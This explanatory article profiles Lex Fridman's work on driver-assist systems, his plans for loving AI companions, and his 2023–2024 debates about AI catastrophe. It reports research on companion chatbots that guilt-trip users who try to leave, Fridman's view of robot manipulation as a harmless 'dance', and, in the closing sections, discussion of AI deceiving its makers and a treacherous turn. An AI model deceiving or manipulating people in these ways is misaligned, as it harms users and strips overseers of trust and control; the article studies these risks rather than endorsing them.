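# Lex Fridman's optimism about AGI and his philosophy of love and trust

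## Lex Fridman's work and his good-faith interviews

Lex Fridman is an American computer scientist and a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He hosts the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he interviews scientists, company founders, politicians and artists for hours at a time. He has long held that people and AI can flourish together and that people can form loving bonds with machines. He accepts that AI could drive humanity extinct but thinks that hope outweighs the danger. By December 2025 his YouTube channel had close to five million subscribers, according to *The Idiot* (2025), Maddy Crowell's profile of him in Columbia Journalism Review.

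Fridman was born in Soviet Tajikistan and grew up in Moscow. He was about 11 when his family moved to the Chicago area, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. He studied at Drexel University in Philadelphia, where his father is a professor of plasma physics, and finished a doctorate there in 2014 on how computers and phones can recognize their users by their behavior. In 2015 he joined MIT, where he used cameras and machine learning to study how drivers behave in partly automated cars. Since 2022 he has worked at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems. He started his podcast in 2018 as The Artificial Intelligence Podcast and renamed it after himself in 2020.

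Several terms come up often in Fridman's conversations about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human experts across most fields of intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in all or nearly all fields. Alignment means making an AI system's goals agree with what people want or value. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI destroys human civilization. Fridman put his at 10 percent in 2025.

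Fridman's first guest, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, explained to him why alignment matters. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Max Tegmark* (2018), Tegmark pointed out that parents are much more intelligent than their two-year-olds, which works out well because the parents' goals agree with the child's. But humans drove a species of rhinoceros to extinction because they were more intelligent than the rhinos and wanted other things, even though they bore them no malice.

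### Flawed drivers and flawed cars

Fridman's optimism about people and machines also appears in his engineering work on cars. In *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Fridman (2018) held that driving is very difficult, that humans are great at it, and that engineers can get humans and automation to collaborate. He thought most people in the field believed the opposite on all three points.

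From this he drew a distinction between two engineering goals. A fully autonomous car has to see, plan and steer almost perfectly, because nobody is there to catch its mistakes. Under what he called shared autonomy, the car's seeing and steering need only be good, since a human remains responsible. The exceptional performance has to come in sensing the driver's state, communicating with the driver and adapting to that person. His instruction to designers was to "solve the human-robot interaction problem perfectly and the perception-control problem imperfectly." He set out seven principles:

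- Keep the driver in the loop, and treat shared and full autonomy as different projects.
- Build every part of the car to learn from data, including rare and awkward cases.
- Watch the driver as rigorously as the road.
- Use the car's perception to inform the driver, above all about what the system cannot do.
- Let each car adapt to its own driver until it no longer behaves like any other car.
- Communicate the system's flaws instead of concentrating only on removing them.
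- Judge safety and enjoyment for the human and the car together, not component by component.

Fridman's team built a prototype along these lines. It estimated where the driver was looking, how hard the driver was thinking and what the driver was doing, 30 times a second, and combined this with data from the outward cameras into a single estimate of risk. Either a glance at a phone or a pedestrian ahead could raise the estimate. The car showed the driver what its algorithms detected and how uncertain those detections were. It also spoke to drivers by name, adjusting its tone to what had caught their attention before.

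Some of the language is unusual for an automotive paper. Fridman compared the driver to a horse trainer, who is partly responsible for how the horse behaves. He wrote that hiding the system's errors wastes a chance to manage trust and to "form a deep bond of understanding with the driver." He also wrote that humans and AI systems both have flaws, and that those flaws can become strengths only when engineers design the two as one system. The paper already contains his later picture of human and machine as imperfect partners.

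The paper offers little evidence, though. Fridman reported that showing drivers the car's view of the world was the most powerful way to communicate its limits, but he gave no measurements. He thought it "far from a close case" whether perfect driving or perfect management of human attention is the harder problem, and he offered the prototype as a serious attempt at the second. The argument also depends on a human who can notice the machine's mistake and take back the wheel, which is reasonable to expect if the driver is paying attention.

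### The 2019 Autopilot study

Fridman's best-known research examined whether drivers pay attention while using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. In 2019 he and his colleagues released *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* as a preprint, meaning other scientists had not yet reviewed it. The team put cameras in Teslas and matched the recordings with data from the vehicles. Drivers covered 34.8 percent of their miles with Autopilot on. The researchers then went through 18,928 moments when Autopilot disengaged, picked out 8,729 "tricky situations" and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time.

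In *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, Rei put the total at 323,384 miles and the number of tricky situations at 8,682, slightly fewer than in the abstract. Drivers anticipated the difficulty in 90.6 percent of these situations and reacted rapidly in another 4.5 percent. The remaining 4.9 percent fell under "other". There were no slow responses or missed hazards. Fridman and his colleagues concluded that drivers in this dataset maintained "functional vigilance", meaning that they could still detect critical signals and judge when to take over.

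Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, publicized the study and invited Fridman to the company's headquarters for an interview. According to Columbia Journalism Review, that interview, the podcast's eighteenth episode, increased its audience from thousands to millions.

Missy Cummings, then a professor at Duke University, called the study "deeply flawed" and criticized its method and small sample. She is a former Navy fighter pilot who, as Vice reported, has spent decades on human factors, the study of how people work with machines and where they fail at it. The study covered 323,384 miles, but they came from a narrow set of drivers, whom the journalist Edward Niedermeyer described in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*. Short-term participants drove cars owned by MIT, after the researchers had checked their criminal and driving records and given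 them more training than an ordinary buyer gets. Long-term participants drove their own Teslas, and the researchers found them partly through online forums, where enthusiasts and shareholders gather. Such people may well drive more carefully than usual when they know a camera is on them.

Fridman and his co-authors acknowledged several limits. Their drivers were tech-savvy, none were teenagers, and vigilance might fade over a longer period. The design has a further problem, because the team examined moments when Autopilot disengaged, so daydreaming during which nothing went wrong would not have been counted. Niedermeyer disclosed his own quarrel with Fridman, who had blocked him on Twitter. He also reported that Fridman blocked Anima Anandkumar, then director of research at the chipmaker Nvidia, after she suggested that he seek peer review. MIT later removed the study from its website, and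 Fridman left the AgeLab, the group where he had done his driving research, for an unpaid post elsewhere in the university.

Earlier research also gave reason for doubt. NASA's studies of automated cockpits found that people find automation harder to monitor as it becomes more reliable, according to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*. In later work from Fridman's old project, MIT researchers used the project's recordings and found a noticeable drop in driver attention with Autopilot on, Electrek reported. Their model used drivers' glances from around the time of 290 occasions when the driver switched the system off. The researchers cautioned that this was not enough to call such systems unsafe, according to InsideEVs.

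When Cummings became a government safety adviser in 2021, Musk responded by calling her record "extremely biased against Tesla". She did sit on the board of Veoneer, a Swedish company that promoted a laser sensor Musk scorned (The Star, 2021). But Veoneer had also funded Fridman's 2018 paper, and her board seat has no bearing on how his team chose its drivers. In 2023 she was still warning that people trust self-driving technology so much that it is "injuring them or killing them", according to Fortune's *An engineering professor warned that people trust self-driving technology so much* (2023).

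The 2019 study suggests that some motivated, well-prepared drivers supervised Autopilot well, but it doesn't establish that people in general keep the right amount of trust in a machine that usually works.

### Love and AI in the early episodes

Fridman talked about love from the very start of his podcast. In 2018, Tegmark asked him whether he would want a household robot to have real experiences or only to act as if it did. Fridman said that he would prefer "the appearance of consciousness", then wondered whether the appearance differs from the thing itself. He compared this to hearing a partner say "I love you" back, and asked how anyone would know that the love is really there. Tegmark responded with a hypothetical operation in which surgeons paralyze a patient, who feels the whole procedure in agony, and then erase the memory. He asked whether Fridman would mind, given that the patient's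 behavior is the same as under ordinary anesthesia. Fridman conceded that having the experience matters, at least in that case.

Near the end, Fridman asked whether an AI system could ever fall in love and connect as humans do, and Tegmark thought it was possible. He also said that many people who study AI seriously foresee mostly bad outcomes, and added, "I really don't like people to be terrified." Fridman regretted that so few were excited about "the possible positive future that we can build together."

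In 2019 he went further with the comedian Whitney Cummings (no relation to his critic), who had commissioned a robot copy of herself for a stage show. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Whitney Cummings*, he told her that he hoped robots would "help us empathize" with other creatures that can suffer, and that they might teach this better than animals do. He asked how hard it would be to build an AI system capable of a "deep, fulfilling, monogamous relationship". She guessed that people would love robots perhaps more deeply than they love humans, partly because a robot can't cheat or leave. Fridman wasn't sure that safety was enough. He asked whether a deep connection needs some mystery and danger, and defended passion against her more practical view of it. Two years later he described a plan to build AI companions himself.

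In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described the novelist Philip K. Dick, who doubted that the world is real but believed that love and compassion last. Fridman then asked whether love and the human spirit persist across multiple realities, to find out Goertzel's view rather than to state a belief of his own.

Fridman's questions can easily be mistaken for his opinions, because he thinks aloud and often states an idea at length before asking about it. When Whitney Cummings played down the fear of robots, he compared AI to nuclear weapons before Hiroshima and described a technology moving too fast for anyone to stop. He introduced this as "the worry that people have", so it shows that he understood the fear, but not that he shared it. Phrases such as "I'm hoping" and "I would prefer" indicate that he is giving his own view, while a question on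 its own shows only what interests him.

### Good faith and its critics

Fridman's interviewing style follows from the same trust in people. Good faith means treating the other person as sincere and trying to understand them before judging them. In his introduction to the *Saagar Enjeti* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he tries to learn "without ego and with empathy" and has no agenda beyond "a bit of a hope to add more love to the world." He says he is not a journalist, and he identifies with the guileless prince of Dostoevsky's novel *The Idiot*. He lets guests speak for hours and seldom interrupts.

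Critics think this lets powerful people avoid scrutiny. Julia Black, in Business Insider in 2023, called the show a safe space for the "anti-woke tech elite" and quoted a biologist's report that some scientists feared he was adding to a "cacophony of misinformation". She also saw in his work the central idea that "individuals can be trusted to use technology to become better versions of ..." In Current Affairs the same year, Nathan Robinson granted that Fridman seemed to genuinely want to understand the left, but argued that his neutrality leaves falsehoods unchallenged. Helen Lewis wrote in The Atlantic in 2024 that he "does not maintain even a thin veneer of journalistic detachment" and had interviewed personal friends. She faulted him for letting Donald Trump make false claims about an incident at Arlington National Cemetery.

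He does push back at times, though not always well. When Trump called Kamala Harris a communist in that 2024 interview, Fridman objected that he and many listeners disagreed. Trump switched to "Marxist". Fridman replied that her father was the Marxist, which was false too, and they moved on.

Fridman's defenders value what his patience brings out. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel-winning physicist at MIT, told the Boston Globe in 2024 that Fridman helps people understand science and works at a "higher intellectual level" than many journalists on the subject. Manolis Kellis, another MIT professor, called him a listener who is "not pushing an agenda or trying to seem smart." Both are Fridman's colleagues, but Bhaskar Sunkara, a socialist editor and former guest, made a similar case, telling Columbia Journalism Review that people who talk at length on their own terms reveal how they see the world.

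How much Fridman's patience helps the listener depends on the guest. It works well with a physicist explaining a theory, who usually has little reason to mislead. But when a politician is defending a record, an interviewer's silence mostly helps the politician, who has plenty of reason to mislead. AI executives, whom Fridman interviews often, are both explaining a technology and selling it. Tegmark had warned him about this in the first episode, observing that the people on panels who say there is nothing to worry about are the ones from companies, and that income shapes belief. Fridman has given the same long hearing to people with the opposite message, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023 and Roman Yampolskiy in 2024, who both expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe.

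## The 2021 plan for AI companions built on love and trust

Fridman traces his wish for loving machines to his own loneliness. Answering listeners' questions in a January 2021 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that he had been popular as a child in Russia but felt like an outcast after moving to America. This made him wonder whether programs could offer the connection he missed. Companies already sold similar programs. Eugenia Kuyda, for example, co-founded Replika, a chatbot app that offers its users a friend. She started it as a way to grieve after a hit-and-run driver killed her close friend. Fridman called her line of work "near and dear to my heart" when he introduced her in the podcast's 2020 episode *Eugenia Kuyda*.

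Fridman set out his plan in July 2021, when Andrew Huberman, a Stanford neurobiologist, interviewed him for Huberman Lab's *Dr. Lex Fridman*. He wanted every home to have an AI companion, a system designed for an ongoing personal relationship with its user. He believed that most people carry a loneliness they have never explored, and that exploring it with a machine would make them "better people towards each other." Huberman Lab's *Essentials*, released in May 2025, is a shortened version of the same recording, so it doesn't show what he thought by then.

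### Memory, flaws and saying no

Fridman thought that a machine stops being a servant when it pleasantly surprises its owner, who from then on sees it as a being that struggles in the world as people do. He said that most roboticists discourage this view and try to avoid even naming their robots. He called the human habit of seeing life in objects a "superpower" and wanted engineers to use it.

Fridman thought the bond depended mostly on memory. He said some of his closest friends were still those from high school, although they had become very different people, because they remembered what they had been through together. The AI systems of 2021 could recognize people sitting at a table with microphones, but could not recall that shared experience the next time they met. They lacked lifelong learning, the ability to keep learning from experience over a long period. Researchers did not know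 how to achieve it, and Fridman hoped to work on it himself.

His example was a refrigerator, which is there when someone heartbroken eats ice cream late at night. He found it tragic that the refrigerator forgets these moments, and thought its owner would become very attached to it if it remembered them. He said shared memory would "change everything" even without emotions or the other features he wanted.

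Fridman also wanted people to feel heard. He regards friendship as a sort of talk therapy, and he thought engineers could build systems that ask the right questions and listen, as he tries to do on his podcast. He wanted the machine to have flaws too, in line with his older idea that flawed humans and flawed robots can do more together. His dog, a Newfoundland of more than 200 pounds that moved as if it were small, had endeared itself to him with its clumsiness.

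Finally, the machine needed an identity and goals of its own, so that it could refuse a request. Huberman, who had never imagined a robot saying no to him, remarked that such a robot could tell its owner that his thinking was wrong, and Fridman added that it could also leave.

### The ability to leave

A companion that remembers everything knows a great deal about its user. Fridman pointed out that friends also collect secrets about each other, but a company, unlike a friend, can erase what it has learned. He therefore wanted users to own all their data and to be able to delete it and leave at any time. He also wanted the company to explain what it does with the data in language people really understand, rather than in legal terms. He predicted that users with this control would stay.

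Huberman restated this as the idea that the possibility of a clean breakup keeps people together. Fridman agreed and said that a happy marriage requires easy divorce because "the ability to leave is what enables love."

This argument has some merit, because staying is a choice when a person is free to leave and may otherwise have nothing to do with affection. The freedom to leave also gives the other party a reason to behave well. But Fridman's own favorite example, his parents' long marriage, partly contradicts the argument. Later in the conversation, he praised the marriage and said that Soviet couples of their time stayed together because society frowned on divorce. He said they learned to put in the work, and the rewards came afterwards. He hoped for a lifelong bond himself, though "not by force."

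So the ability to leave easily may not be what creates love between people, and a marriage can benefit from being somewhat hard to leave. The case for making software easy to leave is much stronger, because a company that stores someone's memories and earns money from their attention has a commercial reason to make leaving painful.

### A layer in every device

Fridman mainly imagined a layer of software, almost an operating system, rather than a robot. It would be in every device people use, much as most people once used their computers through Windows, and would make machines less "soulless". In the home it might be a family member, like a dog that could also speak and understand why its owner was excited or hurt. He thought a voice that could listen would be enough to help with loneliness, even without a body.

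Online, the same companion would represent its user on Twitter, find things that made that person feel good or challenged their thinking, and keep them out of spirals of anger. Huberman suggested that it might unfollow accounts that had left him feeling worse by the end of the week, and Fridman liked the idea. He said that the home companion and the social network were "a hundred percent the same thing", since both depended on a system that knew one person well.

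He wanted to change the objective function, the formula that defines success for a machine-learning system. Social networks optimize for engagement, roughly the time and attention people give them, whereas his companion would optimize for the user's long-term growth and happiness. He thought this would also make more money in the end, because people had begun to notice that they felt bad after a week on Twitter. Others told him that engagement would always win.

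Nobody knows how to express long-term growth as a formula. Fridman had told Huberman earlier in the conversation that a machine needs a very clear statement of its goal, and that providing one is among the hard problems of AI. His solution was to let users judge, so that the companion would learn which interactions had made them into someone they were happy to be. He thought that if believing the Earth is flat made someone happy and a good parent, the system should show them as much flat-earth material as possible, along with good arguments against it if they had said they liked a challenge.

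This protects people from a central censor, as he intended. But it measures a person's growth by their contentment, which flattery can also raise.

Some of his conditions are also in tension with each other, and he didn't say which should take priority. He wanted the companion to belong to its user and serve that person's interests, but also to have its own goals and be free to leave. He wanted people to be able to erase their data in a moment, though that data would include the shared memories that, in his view, made the machine a friend.

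### Screaming Roombas, robot rights and depression

As a small experiment on himself, Fridman had programmed some of his seven or eight Roombas, which are robot vacuum cleaners, to scream and moan as if in pain when someone kicked or touched them. Almost immediately he felt that they were human. He had meant to make a YouTube video about it but dropped the idea because it seemed cruel. He also found it hard to kick his legged robots, although they recover impressively. To do it, he had to start seeing the robot as an object, as he imagined surgeons must see a patient.

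He also told Huberman that robots will eventually have rights, because a deep relationship with a robot requires people to see it as an entity that deserves respect. He compared this to people's difficulty with the idea of animal rights.

The Roombas only weakly support this. A recorded scream changed how Fridman felt within moments without affecting a vacuum cleaner's capacity to feel. The experiment shows how easily a designer can evoke sympathy, and a company could use the same trick to sell subscriptions. Fridman bases his argument for rights on what humans need in order to love a machine, whereas the case for animal rights usually rests on animals' capacity to suffer. In 2018, he had conceded to Max Tegmark that having an experience matters and that behaving as if one has it may not be enough.

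He did think that some machines would suffer. In the January 2021 episode, a listener who had struggled with depression asked whether human-like AI might become depressed. Fridman answered that suffering is a fundamental property of consciousness. He said AI systems that live among people and form meaningful relationships with them would need some properties of consciousness, and therefore at least the possibility of depression, unlike systems that only outperform humans at particular tasks. He called this a hypothesis.

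If Fridman was right, his plan has a serious moral problem, because it would mean building companions that can suffer. He found this unfortunate but not a reason to stop. There has since been reason to doubt that users need companions that can suffer, because people have become attached to Replika and similar apps without good evidence that the software can be depressed.

### Danger and manipulation

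When Huberman asked about danger, Fridman replied that AI able to lock people up or control how they live was "very, very, very far away." He saw more danger in autonomous weapons and in how nations might use them against each other. In January he had named social media as the greatest threat from AI, so his planned AI companion was partly meant to remedy that harm.

Fridman knew the argument that AI might improve without limit. David Silver, who led work on the game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, had told him that the team had not found AlphaZero's ceiling. Fridman said that a similar process in a field that affects whole societies could be terrifying, but he found it exciting, provided that people supervised it correctly and aligned its goals with their own. He did not discuss how hard alignment might be to achieve.

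Huberman then suggested that a robot might steer its owner more subtly, the way puppies and babies get what they want by being cute, while the owner felt in charge. This didn't trouble Fridman, who saw power dynamics as part of what makes relationships rich and described a robot's manipulation as "a dance of pulling away, push and pull." By 2023 he was much more worried about persuasive AI.

Fridman's answer covers only the person and the AI. Most AI companions also have a company behind them that chooses what the software optimizes but doesn't take part in the relationship or share its risks. His rules on data would limit the company's power, but they wouldn't stop a system from manipulating its user's feelings during a conversation.

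### What became of the startup

In July 2021, Fridman had not decided whether to start a company. He said he would do it if he had the guts, and that perhaps the time had not come. Colleagues who knew the difficulty of lifelong learning doubted him, and he found the work lonely.

He had also just parted ways with Boston Dynamics, the maker of Spot, the four-legged robot that first convinced him robots had a magic nobody else saw. His software let a legged robot show affection much as a dog does. But the company had no interest in human-robot interaction and sold Spot to monitor dangerous industrial sites so that people could stay away. Fridman compared the split to a breakup and planned to work with other robot makers.

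More than a year later, after a trip to wartime Ukraine, he returned to Huberman Lab for its hundredth episode, *Dr. Lex Fridman*. He had built prototypes but still had not started the company. He now planned to begin with a social media company whose algorithms would later run robots in the home. He had given away his MIT salary, hoping that an empty bank account would force him to start, but then the podcast began to make money. He put startups' odds of success in the single digits and admitted that his comfortable life gave him excuses, but he still described the project as a calling.

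In the same conversation he raised what may be the best objection to his own plan. He had met many people at the drug company Pfizer and liked them all, and he concluded that a company can do evil even when everyone in it is good. He thought the same could be true of social media companies. A founder who talks sincerely about love would face the same pressures.

There is no sign that he ever launched it. In late November 2026, Fridman listed his podcast, research and lectures on his website, but no company. He still included human-AI interaction among his research interests.

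### How today's companions compare

Other companies have built much of what he described. Memory is the condition they have come closest to meeting. In April 2025 OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, and companion apps also store facts about their users. Engineers mostly did this without solving lifelong learning: the software saves notes or old messages and feeds the relevant ones back to the model, which stays the same. That may be good enough for someone who wants the refrigerator to remember last night.

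There is also evidence that he was right about feeling heard. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a week-long study, people felt less lonely after their sessions. Feeling heard by the chatbot was an important reason for the relief.

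Longer trials are less encouraging. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people sent more than 300,000 messages. Researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Voice seemed to help at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to lower emotional dependence.

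Across all the groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less social with other people. Those who trusted it more also tended to depend on it more. This is close to the opposite of what Fridman hoped for, but it doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness, because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without a chatbot.

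In a larger set of trials with 3,532 people, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). A moderate setting produced the most attachment. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health. Fridman seems to have been right that people would bond with such machines, but the bond alone doesn't appear to make people better off.

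Few products let the AI leave the user. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly as a precaution in case the models' welfare matters. The user can open a new chat immediately, so this is far from a companion leaving. Most products are closer to the machine that is always there and never gets bored, which troubled a speaker at the start of the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Rana el Kaliouby*.

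His conditions on data are only partly met. Many services let users delete their chats, but for several months in 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case made OpenAI keep conversations that users had deleted. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million that year, partly because its privacy policy was inadequate. Users also depend on the company staying in business. Landymore (2026) reported in *Other AI Companies Should Be Very Afraid of What Just Happened* that Character.AI, one of the best-known companion platforms, had gone bankrupt by October 2026.

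The robot in every home is further off. In November 2026, the Las Vegas company Realbotix was taking pre-orders for talking humanoids, essentially torsos without arms, at just under $12,000, according to *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* (Thompson, 2026).

Several popular companion apps also work against the freedom to leave, which Fridman thought made love possible. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The chatbots answered about four in ten with emotional pressure, such as guilt or hints about something the user would miss. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. One of the six apps, Flourish, is designed for wellbeing and used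 none of these tactics, so the pressure is a design choice.

In the same experiments, people who noticed the manipulation were more inclined to quit the app altogether. This gives Fridman some support, since it is roughly what he would have predicted for a companion that makes it hard to leave.

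## The arguments of 2023 and 2024 with guests who expect catastrophe

Fridman released his interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. The interview runs for more than three hours. Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer, has argued for some two decades that superintelligent AI will probably kill everyone unless people first learn to align it, and he thinks they are far from knowing how.

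By then Fridman had changed his mind about how close the danger was. In 2021 he had told Huberman that AI able to control people's lives was very far away. A few days before the Yudkowsky episode, he introduced an interview with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, by calling this a critical moment and saying he believed society would be fundamentally transformed within our lifetime (The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*). He found superintelligence both exciting and terrifying. He feared the police state of George Orwell's *1984* and also the society of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where people come to love their oppression. He didn't connect the second fear to his own years of planning machines for people to love, though the two are awkward to reconcile.

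### Yudkowsky on openness, charity and the single try

Fridman and Yudkowsky disagreed early on about whether OpenAI should publish GPT-4 for anyone to use and modify. Fridman thought openness would let many more people study safety while the systems were still fairly weak. Yudkowsky was firmly against it. According to a machine-written summary, TwinMind's *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said that open-sourcing such systems uses up the time remaining until everyone dies. He rejected the argument that someone else would do it anyway, just as he would reject it as a reason to build more nuclear weapons.

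Fridman made the same case to Roman Yampolskiy a year later. Yampolskiy agreed that open source had been wonderful for ordinary software, but he thought that publishing AI agents, which act on their own, would give weapons to psychopaths.

They also differed over how to treat an opponent's view. Fridman likes to "steelman" people he disagrees with, which means restating their position in its strongest form. Yudkowsky wanted people to describe his position as he would describe it himself, rather than strengthen it. Fridman replied that he meant restating a view on the assumption that its holder is brilliant and has thought about it honestly. But someone can assume all that and still misunderstand the argument.

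Some listeners thought this was what happened. In *Dangers of AI and the End of Human Civilization*, a LessWrong forum discussion, several described how Yudkowsky kept trying to get Fridman to work through a thought experiment in which he was a human mind running at computer speed, shut in a box on a planet of much slower aliens. The point was to see, from that mind's point of view, how much a faster and smarter mind could get away with. Fridman kept changing the subject.

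Fridman later raised a serious objection. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and he asked whether that text has a deep humanness in it that might make a mind trained on it less alien. Yudkowsky called the text a mere shadow of humanity. He said an alien could learn from it what people are like inside, but learning to predict the next word does not make a system a person. An actor can play a murderer convincingly without being one, and a machine can play a kind human in the same way.

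One listener sided with Fridman, arguing that different methods for finding the highest point of a mathematical function tend to find the same point, so training on human data might produce a humanlike mind. Another replied that these methods find only a nearby peak, which depends on where they start. Neither argument settled the question. Fridman's idea gives some reason to expect humanlike behavior from AI systems trained on human data, but much less reason to expect human motives.

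Yudkowsky argued that people get only one try at alignment, because scientists normally learn by failing, often for decades, and nobody would survive a failure with a superintelligent system. If the researchers who founded the field in 1956 had needed to get AI right the first time or die, he said, we would all be dead. Fridman hoped that people could learn enough from weaker systems first, and perhaps use them to help solve alignment. Yudkowsky doubted that this would work. People train these systems by rewarding answers they approve of, so a system learns to win approval, and on alignment people can't reliably tell a good answer from a persuasive one. He also argued that a weak system can't deceive its makers very well, so its honesty is little evidence that a stronger one would be honest.

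Yudkowsky conceded that progress had been smoother than he had predicted, which helps Fridman's case. When they discussed how anyone would recognize general intelligence, Yudkowsky compared the situation to slowly boiling a frog. Fridman asked whether one might kiss the frog and turn it into a prince, meaning that the change could be sudden and unmistakable. Yudkowsky said he had expected more of that, and was surprised that GPT-4 was "kind of on the threshold." But he thought gradual progress made it harder to know when to stop, because by the time everyone agreed that a system was generally intelligent, the economy might already depend on it.

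Near the end of their conversation, Fridman brought up love, which he called one of the most important parts of being human. Yudkowsky imagined two AIs, each of which would rather the other be happy than sad. He thought a future like that would have at least a little meaning, and that it was more optimistic than the one he expected. Fridman had long treated love as something engineers could aim for, but Yudkowsky worried that nothing in the way companies train AI makes it likely to appear.

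### Can defenses keep up?

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and author of *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, came on the podcast in 2024. In the podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman began by saying that engineers who build the leading systems generally put the probability of AGI killing everyone at about 1 to 20 percent. Yampolskiy put it at 99.99 percent, with many more nines. Fridman said he was excited about the future and believed it would be good, partly because of the technology humans create, but that "we must absolutely not do so with blinders on". He first gave his own estimate, 10 percent, the following year.

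The range comes from his conversations, not a survey, and people who think the odds are much worse may have chosen not to build such systems. It is also less reassuring than he makes it sound. A 20 percent chance of death is higher than the risk in one round of Russian roulette, and even a 1 percent chance for eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths.

Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building a perpetual motion machine. He argued that the most complex software ever written would have to work without bugs on the first try and stay free of them for a hundred years or more. Unlike a stolen credit card, which a bank can replace, the loss of humanity would be irreversible.

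Fridman's main answer was that danger grows gradually, so defenses can grow with it. He saw a big leap from getting a chatbot to do something its developers didn't intend to killing billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the harm is small only because the systems are still weak, and that it will grow with their abilities.

Fridman then said that there are only so many ways to kill a lot of people, such as cutting off the power, using nuclear weapons or releasing a virus, and that people could think these through and prepare. Yampolskiy compared this to squirrels planning to kill humans. The squirrels would have some ideas, but none of the ones that humans could come up with. Yampolskiy accepted that defenders could keep up for a while, but said that in the end they have to protect everything, while an attacker needs only one opening.

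They also disagreed about how much warning there would be. Fridman thought GPT-4 would give people a good idea of what GPT-5 could do, and he couldn't see how a system that helps write emails could be followed by one that ends civilization. Yampolskiy pointed out that developers learn what a model can do only after training it. He described a hypothetical nine-month training run in which the system becomes superintelligent after two months and nobody tests it until the end.

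Fridman expected that the first dramatic AI accident, well short of destroying civilization, would make everyone take the danger seriously. Governments would regulate, and engineers would start something like a Manhattan Project for defense. He told Yampolskiy that he fundamentally believed people can find ways to protect themselves once they face a danger. Yampolskiy compared accidents to vaccines because he thought people would worry less after each one. If an AI accident killed 12 people, he expected others to point out that smoking kills far more, and the work to continue.

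Fridman also said that many of his disagreements in the interview were "just playing Devil's Advocate", so he doesn't hold every objection he raised. But the belief that people can defend themselves is clearly his own, and he returned to it several times. He said it all felt like an engineering problem and that he didn't understand "why we're screwed". Yampolskiy answered that ten times the computing power reliably makes a better model, but ten times the money does not buy ten times the safety.

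Gradual defense works well against failures that people can see, but deception is harder to defend against. Fridman expected the first AI lies to be clumsy, so that researchers would catch them and learn how to prevent worse ones. Yampolskiy was more worried about a system that behaves well while it is weak and changes once it is strong, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. Fridman himself gave the best example, Stalin, who seemed a normal follower of Lenin until he had complete control, so no small accident would have warned anyone about him.

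Yampolskiy's argument has a gap too. He may be right that nobody can prove a complex, self-modifying system safe forever, but nobody can prove that of a hospital or a power grid either. Such a system may be certain to have a bug eventually, but not necessarily one that kills everybody. His reasoning supports great caution much better than his estimate of 99.99 percent. Fridman came close to saying this when he separated the mathematical claim that perfect security is impossible from the practical question of how much damage AI had done.

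Fridman's weakest argument was about agents. In his 2024 interview with Yampolskiy, he said that companies' talk of superintelligence was largely marketing, that they were making tools, and that the methods of the time didn't seem to support an AI that makes its own decisions and deceives everyone about them. When Yampolskiy asked how likely he was to be wrong about this, Fridman agreed that the probability was not 0 or 1 percent. Two years later, AI companies were selling agents that worked for long stretches without supervision.

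### Meaning when machines do everything better

Yampolskiy also worries about futures in which everyone survives. He calls one of these dangers ikigai risk, after the Japanese word for a reason to live. He explained ikigai as work that a person is good at, that pays, and that society needs. If machines do every job better, people lose it within a generation.

Fridman pointed out that humans still play chess and hold tournaments even though computers are far better at it. He asked why people couldn't likewise invent more games and competitions and "let the AI focus on the productivity". Yampolskiy called this an option and extended the idea. He has proposed giving each person a private virtual universe, which would also make alignment easier because an AI would have to satisfy only one person at a time instead of getting eight billion to agree.

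Fridman objected that people may want to be in tension with each other, because they come to understand themselves through conflict. He asked whether anyone would really want a life without suffering. Yampolskiy would keep some unhappiness but move the whole scale up, so that the worst anyone could feel would be close to zero.

Chess shows that people can enjoy and admire a skill after machines have surpassed them at it, but chess was always a game, and nobody depended on the moves. Nurses and translators get some of the meaning of their jobs from being needed by other people, and a tournament can't replace that. Fridman seemed to feel the problem himself, since earlier in the conversation he had described a bad future in which humans are like squirrels, fed dopamine and busy with fun activities while their soul is lost.

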